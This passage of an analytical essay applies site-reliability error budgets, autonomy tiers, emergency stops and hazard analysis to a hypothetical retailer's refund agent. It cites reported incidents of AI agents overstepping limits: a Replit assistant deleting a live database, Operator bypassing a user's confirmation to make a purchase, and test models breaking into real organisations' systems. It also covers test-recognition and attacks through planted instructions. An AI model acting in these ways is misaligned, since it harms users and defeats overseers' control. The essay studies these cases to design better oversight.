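| Caution | 600 failures or 150 wrong payments | Needs approval for decisions that the grader flags | Investigates the largest causes and postpones risky features |
| Restricted | 800 failures or 200 wrong payments | Handles simple requests, with approval for flagged decisions, and only drafts decisions on photo requests | Releases only fixes |
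| Suspended | 1,600 failures, or an audit finding that over 20% of a day's runs failed | Only drafts decisions, while staff make all payments and write to customers | Finds the cause before restarting the agent |

As in the retailer's specification, the agent's mistakes count even if an employee corrects them. The policy uses provisional verdicts from audits and the calibrated grader. The agent moves up only one tier at a time, after an audit puts its failures at least 100 below the limit that triggered the restriction and its wrong payments at least 25 below the limit for wrong payments. A separate rule covers failures that require an immediate stop regardless of the budget.

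With 1,000 failures and 250 wrong payments, the agent starts in the restricted tier. Staff take over its 4,000 photo requests and approve about 1,070 flagged decisions on simple requests. This takes about 27 staff hours a day, less than half the time needed to approve everything. About 210 wrong outcomes reach customers in 28 days, nearly as few as if staff approved everything.

The agent keeps drafting decisions on photo requests so that the retailer can compare them with the staff's decisions and tell whether a new model is good enough to take the work back. If the agent never improves, the retailer can make the narrower role permanent and set a new target for it.

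For rollbacks, the retailer keeps each version's code, prompts, policies and tool permissions together, as Telukunta and colleagues recommend. Otherwise it could restore an old prompt that doesn't work with the current tools.

### Testing the policy on paper

Tipton and Bramley advise teams to "war-game" a policy with invented scenarios before adopting it. For the retailer, this exercise shows why a simpler rule, such as "employees approve everything while the agent is over budget", would work badly.

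The first difficulty is reviewer load. Checking all 714 daily runs at five minutes each takes about 60 staff hours, a full day's work for eight people, seven days a week. If their time costs $24 an hour (an invented figure that matches the $4 saved on a ten-minute refund), the checks cost the retailer $40,000 per window, while the failures cost it only $11,478.

Each reviewer would see about 90 decisions a day, and four or five of them would be wrong. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 95% of the time, so careful reading would rarely seem worthwhile. Google expects the same problem with AI-written code. It says that checking every line of a much larger volume leads to fatigue and rubber-stamping, and it wants engineers to review designs and policies instead. The retailer could likewise spend more time reviewing the rules the agent follows and less on individual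 decisions.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats human attention as a separate budget, alongside money and reliability. It recommends choosing the plan with the highest expected value after subtracting the computing cost, the expected loss from failures and the human attention required, each with its own weight. If the retailer has 16 staff hours a day for approvals, reviewers can check 192 decisions, so the policy should specify which to check first, such as the largest payments.

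Telukunta and colleagues add that an organisation must have enough oversight capacity for its busiest periods, since reviewers who keep up on average can still fall behind on some days. If refund requests doubled after Christmas, approving everything would take reviewers about 120 hours a day.

Reviewers' corrections can also make the budget appear to recover. Suppose the retailer requires approval for every run whenever more than 800 wrong outcomes have reached customers in 28 days, and drops the requirement when the total returns to 800. The agent still makes 36 mistakes a day, but reviewers catch 80% of them, so only about seven reach customers. After a week, the 28-day total has fallen from 1,000 to 800, and the retailer stops requiring approval. Three weeks later, the reviewed days begin to drop out of the 28-day window, the total rises above 800 again, and the requirement returns.

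This cycle could go on for years, with one week of approvals in every four and no improvement in the agent. Customers would get the promised 96%, but only because of the reviewers. If the retailer waited 14 days for final verdicts, the cycle would lengthen to three weeks with approvals and five without, and the number of wrong outcomes in 28 days would swing between 400 and 1,000. The tiered policy avoids the cycle by counting the mistakes that reviewers correct.

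Chance can cause switching too. An agent with a constant 4% failure rate averages about 800 failures per window, and the rolling total typically moves by about seven from one day to the next. With a single limit of 800, the agent could lose its autonomy on Monday, regain it on Wednesday and lose it again on Friday, leaving staff unsure which requests to expect.

The 100-failure gap makes this much less likely. The agent needs an estimated failure rate of 3.5% or lower to leave the restricted tier. If the retailer audits 500 flagged and 500 unflagged decisions, an agent with a true rate of 4% will pass about one time in 20, and one with a true rate of 5% almost never will. But an agent that has improved to 3.7% will probably stay restricted longer than it should.

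Microsoft's package handles such changes with a circuit breaker, a program that cuts off an agent after too many failures and can trip when the error budget runs out. The breaker has a "half-open" state, in which circuit breakers normally let a few requests through as a test before restoring full service. The retailer could do the same by returning 5% of photo requests to the agent and auditing all of those.

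### Loosening the target and stopping the agent

The quickest way to get back within budget is to lower the target or reclassify failures. If the retailer lowered the SLO from 96% to 95%, the refund agent's 1,000 failures would fit the budget exactly. Reclassifying 50 wrong payments as minor errors would bring wrong payments down to their limit of 200. There might be good reasons for both changes, but the people who propose them will often be those whose releases the policy is blocking.

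GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* shows how a company can allow exceptions openly. GitLab normally gives each team a target of 99.95%, or 20 minutes of failure in 28 days. It gave one team a temporary target of 99.79%, or about 85 minutes, so it could focus on long-term work. GitLab's handbook lists the reason for the exception and a review date of 30 April 2026. Exceptions need approval from a product director, who answers for the business need, and a senior infrastructure manager, who answers for the effect on the service.

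GitLab is fairly generous about the reasons it accepts, though. A team can qualify when it has planned the repairs but doesn't yet have the money for them, or when an important business goal takes priority. A retailer that copied these rules could leave a known fault in its agent for months.

Changes to the definition of failure are harder to judge. GitLab once raised its default limit for a slow request to five seconds because the old limit didn't suit every part of the product. That may well have been right, but it meant that fewer requests counted as failures. The retailer can reduce the temptation to loosen a definition by recalculating the previous three windows whenever it changes one, and publishing the old and new figures side by side. It should also not loosen a target while the agent is over budget.

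Google's policy covers both overcounting and undercounting of errors. If the team finds errors that it should have counted but didn't, it must work on reliability even though the official figure looked fine. The refund agent's auditors could apply this rule whenever they find a type of failure that the grader misses.

These restrictions only work if someone has the authority to stop the agent. On The Prodcast, Brian Singer, a co-founder of Nobl9, said that teams are very often responsible for SLOs without having the authority to act on them. Hidalgo suggested that a product manager, director or vice president should own the decisions that follow from an SLO, depending on how many teams the SLO covers.

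In an emergency, however, there isn't time to wait for a vice president. Google gives its engineers a "Red Button" that can pause all of its agents' actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission everywhere. Under the retailer's policy, any shift supervisor can suspend the refund agent without anyone else's approval, but the heads of customer service and finance must both agree to restart it. The developers who built the agent can also stop it but can't restart it. Stopping the agent by mistake for an hour affects only about 30 requests, so the retailer should make it easy to stop.

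The supervisor also needs a procedure for runs in progress, because the agent may have made a payment but not yet told the customer. Telukunta and colleagues recommend practising these interventions every quarter and recording how long they take. They report that rollbacks and emergency stops on platforms they have worked with remained useful only when people practised them.

### Whether organisations enforce error budgets

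The evidence that companies set SLOs is much better than the evidence that they restrict anything after missing them. McCoy and Forsgren (2020), in *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering*, surveyed 572 people in the industry and found that 46% used SLOs. Of the SLO users who answered the question, 90% took some action after a miss. The most common response, chosen by 73%, was an internal measure without disciplinary consequences. That could mean a release freeze or just a meeting, and the published results don't separate the two.

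More than half of the SLO users didn't review their SLOs regularly, and only 12% reviewed them after exceeding an error budget. Google and the publisher O'Reilly, which both had an interest in promoting SRE, ran the survey together. It reached people who were already interested in the subject, so SLOs were probably less common elsewhere.

GitLab's handbook describes enforcement in more detail, and its policy is milder than Google's example, with no automatic freeze. A team that exceeds 20 minutes in 28 days must commit to improving reliability, and feature work becomes "secondary". After three months in a row over budget, the company "may" add further restrictions. If more than five teams with significant traffic are over budget, GitLab first looks for a shared cause, which saves each team from investigating the same fault.

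Recent surveys by companies that sell monitoring software differ widely on how common SLOs are. In Dynatrace's *AI is changing the reliability game for SREs*, a survey of 919 leaders in SRE and platform engineering, nearly nine in ten organisations use SLOs in at least some systems, and 55% use them widely. In Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), based on 418 responses from July and August 2025, only 24% said their team used SLOs, similar targets or error budgets to detect or reduce slowdowns.

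Much of the difference comes from the questions asked. Dynatrace's figure includes any company with even one SLO, while Catchpoint asked about a particular use by the respondent's own team. Neither figure shows what happens when a budget runs out. Both companies also benefit if readers decide they need better monitoring.

Both surveys suggest that agents will make enforcement harder. Only 13% of Catchpoint's respondents were highly confident they could assess and monitor the reliability of AI components, and an operator that can't reliably measure an agent's failures will struggle to justify taking work away from it. Dynatrace found that SRE teams now spend time checking AI outputs and supervising automated decisions, so some of the manual work has shifted rather than disappeared.

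Singer described a more basic problem on The Prodcast. When managers impose SLOs on teams that had no part in writing them, the teams may create a few to satisfy the requirement and never look at them again. Singer and Hidalgo sell a product meant to help with this, but they admitted that one of their earliest customers left because nobody had persuaded its staff that SLOs were useful.

Tools for enforcing agents' error budgets are easier to find than results from using them. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced a toolkit that includes Agent SRE and can also check every action against a policy, limit an agent's privileges and shut it down in an emergency. Microsoft's description of the package includes no results from companies that have used it to restrict an agent.

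GenBrain AI, which sells a platform for AI agents, says in agent.ceo's *Agent Error Budgets* (2026) that it runs its six agents on error budgets. Each agent has a monthly budget, from 1% of tasks for the "CEO" to 5% for marketing. An agent that exceeds its budget enters "conservative mode", in which it can use only prompts with a documented success rate of at least 95%, can't try new tools, needs approval for unusual tasks, and gets one attempt before it must ask for help.

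The company's infrastructure agent had a 3% budget and reached 4.8% after two failed deployments and a rollback. It spent the last three weeks of the month in conservative mode and needed approval for certain changes from the "CTO", which is also one of the six agents. If those three events were its only failures, it had handled only about 60 tasks, so two failures were enough to exceed the budget.

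agent.ceo also treats an unused budget as a fault, and gives an agent more work if it regularly uses less than 20%. This may suit an agent that drafts marketing posts, but for the refund agent, an unused budget means that fewer customers got the wrong refund. The post is marketing, and its date of 4 August 2026 is unreliable because a copy existed in May. It credits error budgets with a 12% rise in task completion over three months, but the company had no comparable agents working without budgets, and the models or prompts may have improved anyway.

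## Failures that a tolerated rate should not cover

An error budget adds failures together, which assumes that they are similar enough to add and that an operator can trade one for another. Benjamin Treynor Sloss, who founded SRE, writes in *Tenets of SRE* (2017) that a team can spend its budget "on anything we want, as long as we don't overspend it".

Treating all failures as equal is roughly accurate for a website, because one failed page inconveniences a visitor about as much as another, and the visitor can reload it. But the refund agent's total of 1,000 failures counts an error page the same as a message that gave one customer's data to another.

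### Google's own exceptions

Treynor Sloss, a founder of SRE, calls 100% the wrong reliability target for "basically everything" but names pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. Visitors to a website may not notice a tiny failure rate, but a pacemaker acts directly on the heart, so nothing masks a missed beat.

Google also makes an exception for some failures in ordinary software. *Embracing Risk*, the chapter that explains error budgets, compares a contacts app that sometimes fails to load profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. Engineers would fix the pictures promptly. For the leak, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down during the repair, which makes every request fail but prevents more disclosures.

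In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, a later article for USENIX, Treynor Sloss and Tim Falzone write that error budgets worked well when most products were web services that stored little data themselves. Google's products now risk losses that must never occur, such as privacy breaches and lost data, and for these the article calls for "error budgets of zero".

### One disclosure at $50,000

The retailer left the disclosure out of its cost estimates because there is no sensible way to price it. Suppose the retailer prices it at $50,000 anyway (an invented figure) to cover lawyers, customer notices and lost business.

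| Severity class (invented figures) | Failures | Share of failures | Cost | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 20 | 2% | $20 | 0.03% |
| Minor, reversible error | 729 | 72.9% | $1,458 | 2.4% |
| Wrong payment | 250 | 25% | $10,000 | 16.3% |
| Disclosure | 1 | 0.1% | $50,000 | 81.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 100% | $61,478 | 100% |

One disclosure costs as much as 1,250 wrong payments or 25,000 minor errors. Halving the minor errors would avoid only $729 of losses, but it would raise the correctness rate far more than preventing the disclosure would.

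The obvious fix is to weight each failure by its cost. At the earlier average of $11.49 per failure, the budget of 800 failures becomes about $9,200 per window, and one disclosure costs more than five times that.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes a weighted budget, but with much flatter weights. A critical failure counts as 3, a high one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The limit per 1,000 requests is one weighted failure for credit decisions, five for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. If the retailer classed wrong payments as high, missing answers as medium and minor errors as low, the disclosure would make up 0.3% of the weighted total, compared with 81% of the cost. In the paper's worked example, a credit service has one critical failure and one high failure in 100,000 requests. The paper puts this at 50% of the budget, but its formula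 gives 5%, which is healthy on its scale.

Realistic prices are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. The disclosure would be 30% of the cost if priced at $5,000 and 98% if priced at $500,000. Realistic prices can also be used to justify the harm. The disclosure reduces the agent's value to the retailer from $64,522 per window to $14,522, so on these figures the retailer would still profit from an agent that gave away one customer's data every four weeks.

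### Harm that outlasts the window

A rolling window suits failures whose effects end. If an agent discloses someone's address to a stranger, the disclosure drops out of the count after 28 days, even though the stranger still has the address.

Averages can also hide harm that is rare but very large. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent could behave safely 99% of the time, cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%, and still get a good average. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. The floors that Hsu and colleagues set for banks' agents work in much the same way.

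A defender of error budgets can answer that this only requires separate budgets. The retailer already limits wrong payments to 200, and it can set the limit for disclosures at zero, so that even one exceeds the limit no matter how many refunds are correct. Even severe failures can have a tolerated rate. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator uses a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

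That answer seems right about separate budgets, but the comparison with aviation is weaker. Aviation requires flight-critical software to behave deterministically, and engineers model the ways that software can fail. Nobody has a comparable model of how a language model chooses which address to put in a message.

Where possible, the retailer should make a grave failure impossible instead of rare. Hsu and colleagues ask for this on platforms where a bank's staff build many agents. They want the software to block actions outside a stated set, rather than relying on a policy that prohibits them. If the order lookup returns only the records of the customer who has signed in, the agent can't get another customer's address from the database, whatever text it generates. But a hard limit needs a rule that separates allowed actions from forbidden ones, so it can't prevent every wrong payment by an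 agent that has to pay refunds.

### People who never agreed to the budget

The retailer's managers chose to tolerate 800 failures, and its customers probably don't know the number. Visitors to a website don't approve its error budget either, but the people who put up with an outage also get to use the new features that caused it. The customer whose address reached a stranger gains nothing when the retailer saves $4 on a refund, and may never have dealt with the agent at all.

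A rate also doesn't show who bears the harm. An error rate per transaction, for example, doesn't distinguish thousands of trivial discrepancies from a few that ruin somebody. Bajaj recounts the case of Horizon, an accounting system that the British Post Office used from 1999, which was conventional software rather than an agent. Its errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local post offices, because the Post Office's checks took the system's output as correct.

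The best reply is that human work has failure rates too, usually unrecorded. Suppose the retailer's staff send one customer's data to another in one refund out of 10,000 (an invented figure). Replacing the agent with staff would then raise disclosures from one per window to two. Customers never agreed to that rate either, and a company that measures and states its failures is at least easier to hold to account.

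This is a good argument for using the agent, provided the retailer has measured its staff's disclosure rate, but a poor one for giving disclosures an error budget. If a $500 filter would prevent them, a customer can fairly object that the retailer kept the $500 because the disclosures were within that budget.

An internal tolerance also doesn't protect the retailer from claims by customers it harms. When Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger about a refund rule that didn't exist, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for that one answer, however accurate the chatbot was with other passengers. The retailer should plan for individual remedies, such as telling the affected customer about the error, paying compensation, and letting people ask for an employee to handle their refund.

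### Failures that arrive together

If the 800 failures allowed in 28 days are unrelated, about 29 will happen each day. Attackers don't spread their requests evenly. Suppose someone posts a phrase online that makes the agent pay any claim, and 500 people use it on the same day for $200 each. The retailer would use 63% of its overall failure budget and lose $100,000, ten times what wrong payments cost in an ordinary window. Its separate limit on wrong payments would apply only after someone had judged the runs.

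In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) examined how consistently agents respond to the same planted instruction. The data covered 35 instructions that each appeared in at least 20 runs of AgentDojo, a public test in which agents come across an attacker's text while doing other work. On average, 84% of the runs with a given instruction produced the same external effect, such as a payment or a deletion, and the lowest share was 48%. The benchmark dates from 2024, so newer agents may resist such instructions better. But once an attacker has found an instruction that works, the agent's ordinary failure rate does not predict how often it will work again.

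Agents can also fail together without an attacker. Mohammadi simulated fifty purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, for a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a price alert reached all of them at once, every purchase was within the $50,000 limit, but the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times what it was willing to risk, and 48 times with a thousand agents.

Separate companies can share a weakness too. Telukunta and colleagues point out that agents built on the same base model may fail together even though they look independent. If many shops used the same model, a phrase that fooled one shop's agent might fool the others. Each shop would count only its own losses, while a payment company that served all of them would face their combined losses.

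Mohammadi's remedy is a loss-weighted budget enforced before the harm occurs. Software outside the agent's control estimates the unrecoverable loss from each action, adds it to a running total for all the agents, and blocks the action if the total would pass the limit. In the simulation, this kept the company within its limit in all 300 runs. With a circuit breaker that halted the agents once observed losses reached the limit, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when information was instant. They reached 2.2 times the limit when information was delayed by 50 time steps, which was as long as the burst of purchases.

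Like the circuit breaker, the refund agent's autonomy tiers respond to failures after someone has counted them. To limit sudden losses, the retailer needs a cap that the payment system checks before each refund.

Mohammadi's method depends on accurate prices, however. When the software charged half the true price, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs. In another test, the event that set off the purchases also cut the recoverable share of each one from 75% to 25%. The company then exceeded its limit in 59% of runs, while the software's running total still looked safe. So the estimates have to be right for the worst days, and a company has the least data about those days. Caution also has drawbacks. The budget let through only 14% of the purchases in the burst, and a cap on refunds would delay honest customers' refunds after Christmas.

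### Agents that recognise a test

A test gives a useful failure rate only if the agent behaves the same way in the test as it does at work. A language model may detect signs of a test, such as implausible names or a shop with three products, and act more carefully than it would with a real customer. The retailer's test refunds would then understate how often the agent fails at work.

This matters most for grave failures. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The model was running without its usual safeguards, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access. If a newer model took fewer unauthorised actions in the same test, the testers couldn't tell from that result alone whether it was safer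 or had only recognised the test.

A model may also mistake a real situation for a test. In separate incidents, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

An error budget counts real runs, so the refund agent's behaviour in tests doesn't affect its 5% failure rate, which comes from audits of customers' requests. Wrong payments and minor errors are common enough to measure in live traffic. But the agent makes only about one disclosure every 28 days, so an engineer who wants to know what provokes disclosures has to use tests, and a suspicious-looking request designed to extract somebody's address is the kind that a model might recognise as a test.

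The retailer can reduce the problem by building its tests from old customer requests and comparing failure rates on test and live requests of the same type. A large gap would be a warning, though it could also mean that the test requests were easier.

### Why counting can't verify zero

Suppose the retailer sets its allowance for disclosures at zero and wants to show that the agent meets it. If each run has an independent chance p of a disclosure, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the retailer needs enough clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

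(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or about 3 ÷ p

| To show that disclosures are rarer than | Clean runs needed | Time at the refund agent's volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 4 days |
| 1 in 20,000 | About 60,000 | 12 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 11 years |
| Zero | No number is enough | |

Someone also has to check that the runs were clean. At ten minutes each, auditing 60,000 runs would take one person about five years. With an automatic check that finds 90% of disclosures, the retailer would need about 66,600 runs with no detections. If the audit found one disclosure, it would need about 95,000 runs. A new model or prompt largely restarts the count, because the old version's clean runs are weak evidence about the new one.

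A month without a disclosure is therefore weak evidence of a low disclosure rate. If the agent averages one disclosure per window, 37% of windows will have none. The one disclosure that did occur is compatible with a long-run average of anything from one in three years to more than five per window. Mohammadi's simulation is similarly limited, since after 300 runs without an overrun, the chance of an overrun on any given run could still be as high as 1.3%.

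So a zero allowance can be a rule about what people do after a failure, but not a claim about the agent's failure rate. The retailer's rule is to suspend the agent after one confirmed disclosure, however much of the budget is left, until engineers find out how the data escaped and close that route. The agent is worth about $2,300 a day, so a week's suspension costs about $16,000, less than a third of the cost of another disclosure. During the suspension, the retailer should also check what its staff send out, in case they disclose data more often than the agent did.

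### Looking for hazards before anything fails

A rule that takes effect only after a disclosure cannot protect the first victim. For losses like this, Google uses hazard analysis, in which engineers start from a loss and work backwards to the conditions that would allow it. In their chapter on safety engineering, Beyer and colleagues praise the postmortem of the 2019 Google Maps outage in Japan for explaining the problems and the sequence of events clearly and completely. But their chapter is about anticipating outages, and a postmortem can only begin after one.

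In *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, an episode of Google's The Prodcast, Klein uses a butter knife and an electrical socket to show how reliable things can cause harm together. Both work reliably, but a person who pushes the knife into the socket gets a shock. That shock would not count against an error budget for either object.

Google's method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), part of a safety framework that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Holthaus explains in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that engineers diagram which parts of a system control which others and what feedback each part receives. They then ask when each action would put the system in a hazard state, one that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. An action can be unsafe in four ways.

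| How an action can be unsafe | Invented example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when it should | The agent doesn't pass a suspected fraud to staff |
| It is wrong or inadequate | The agent sends a message that contains another customer's address |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent pays before the warehouse has recorded the parcel |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent keeps one customer's records open while it serves the next |

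Next, the engineers look for causes. For the message with the wrong address, the model might pick the wrong line from its records, or the order lookup might return two customers with the same name. The message service might also deliver a correct message to the wrong person. The retailer can add a control for each cause before the agent handles any requests. It could start every request with an empty session, require a unique order number, and block any message containing an address that doesn't belong to the recipient.

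Counting failures can miss a dangerous condition that has not yet caused harm, as happened before an outage at Google in 2021. A program automatically reduced the computing quotas of services that seemed to use less than their share. For one critical service, it received a usage figure that was far too low and calculated a quota well below what the service needed. The system held the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could object, but it sent no notice that the change was pending. The USENIX article describes the system as being in a hazard state during those weeks. No shortage had yet occurred, so the service's error budget would have looked healthy until the reduction took effect and caused a significant outage.

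Google reports good results from STPA. Klein's colleagues spent about 27 hours analysing a planned program for road closures on Google Maps and found seven design flaws. Nobody had written the code yet, so they fixed the flaws by rewriting a document. Other analyses took a few engineer-weeks each and found hundreds of ways that losses could occur. These accounts come from people who promote the method inside Google, and they don't show how many of the flaws an ordinary design review would have caught. Holthaus also admits that most people who attended the training workshop never tried STPA on their own systems.

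Hazard analysis doesn't eliminate trade-offs either. Snover says that MIT's version, which engineers use for nuclear plants, requires them to solve every problem they find, and that this doesn't work for commercial software. Google's engineers usually complete about a fifth of an analysis and rank the problems partly by how much each would cost to fix. They do this partly because the probability of a rare loss is very hard to estimate. Google still weighs costs against benefits, as with an error budget, but it does so for the ways a loss could happen instead of for a permitted number of losses.

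Holthaus says that in conventional software, the analysis can lead engineers to the lines of code responsible for an unsafe action. No such lines determine a language model's choice of address, so the retailer can't inspect that decision in the same way. It can still use the analysis to decide what the agent may see and do.

### What an error budget would have shown

In July 2025, an AI coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case to illustrate the gap between agents' test scores and their conduct at work. Under an error budget, the deletion would have counted as one failed run. If the assistant had attempted 1,000 tasks that month and failed at 50 (invented figures), its success rate would have been 95% whether one of those failures was a deleted database or a misspelt label. An error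 budget policy might then have restricted the assistant, but only after the data was gone. Withholding permission to delete live data is more useful because it makes the deletion impossible, whereas a model may fail to follow an instruction.

OpenAI's Operator, an agent that acts for users on the web, once bypassed its user's confirmation and made an unauthorised purchase. The amount may have been trivial, but the agent had ignored its user's right to decide. An indicator that measured only whether purchases went through would have counted this run as a success, so even a perfect record would have hidden the failure.

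Serious incidents often escape monitoring. Bajaj collected 36 publicly documented failures of AI and other automated systems and found that 19 had set off no alert. People discovered those 19 through audits, manual reviews or complaints, and until then none would have counted against an error budget. The sample leans towards cases that reached courts and regulators, so the share may differ for failures in general.

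In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In three incidents, models that were trying to solve exercises about fictional targets broke into the systems of three real organisations. TechSpot reports that the incidents involved six runs, or about 0.004% of the total. A 99.99% target would have allowed 14 failed runs, so Anthropic would have used less than half of its error budget and had no reason to stop. If the indicator had measured only whether models solved the exercises, these six runs might not have counted as failures.

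A hazard analysis would have started from all the runs in which the dangerous condition existed. Here, models without their usual safeguards could reach the internet even though they had been told they had no access, and this could have been true in many runs that harmed nobody. The condition is easy to name in hindsight, and engineers who analysed the tests beforehand might still have trusted that the test environment was isolated. But they could have checked the connection before the first run, when there were no failures to count.

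Anthropic did not treat the six runs as an acceptable rate. It agreed to an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR's investigators can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information with them.
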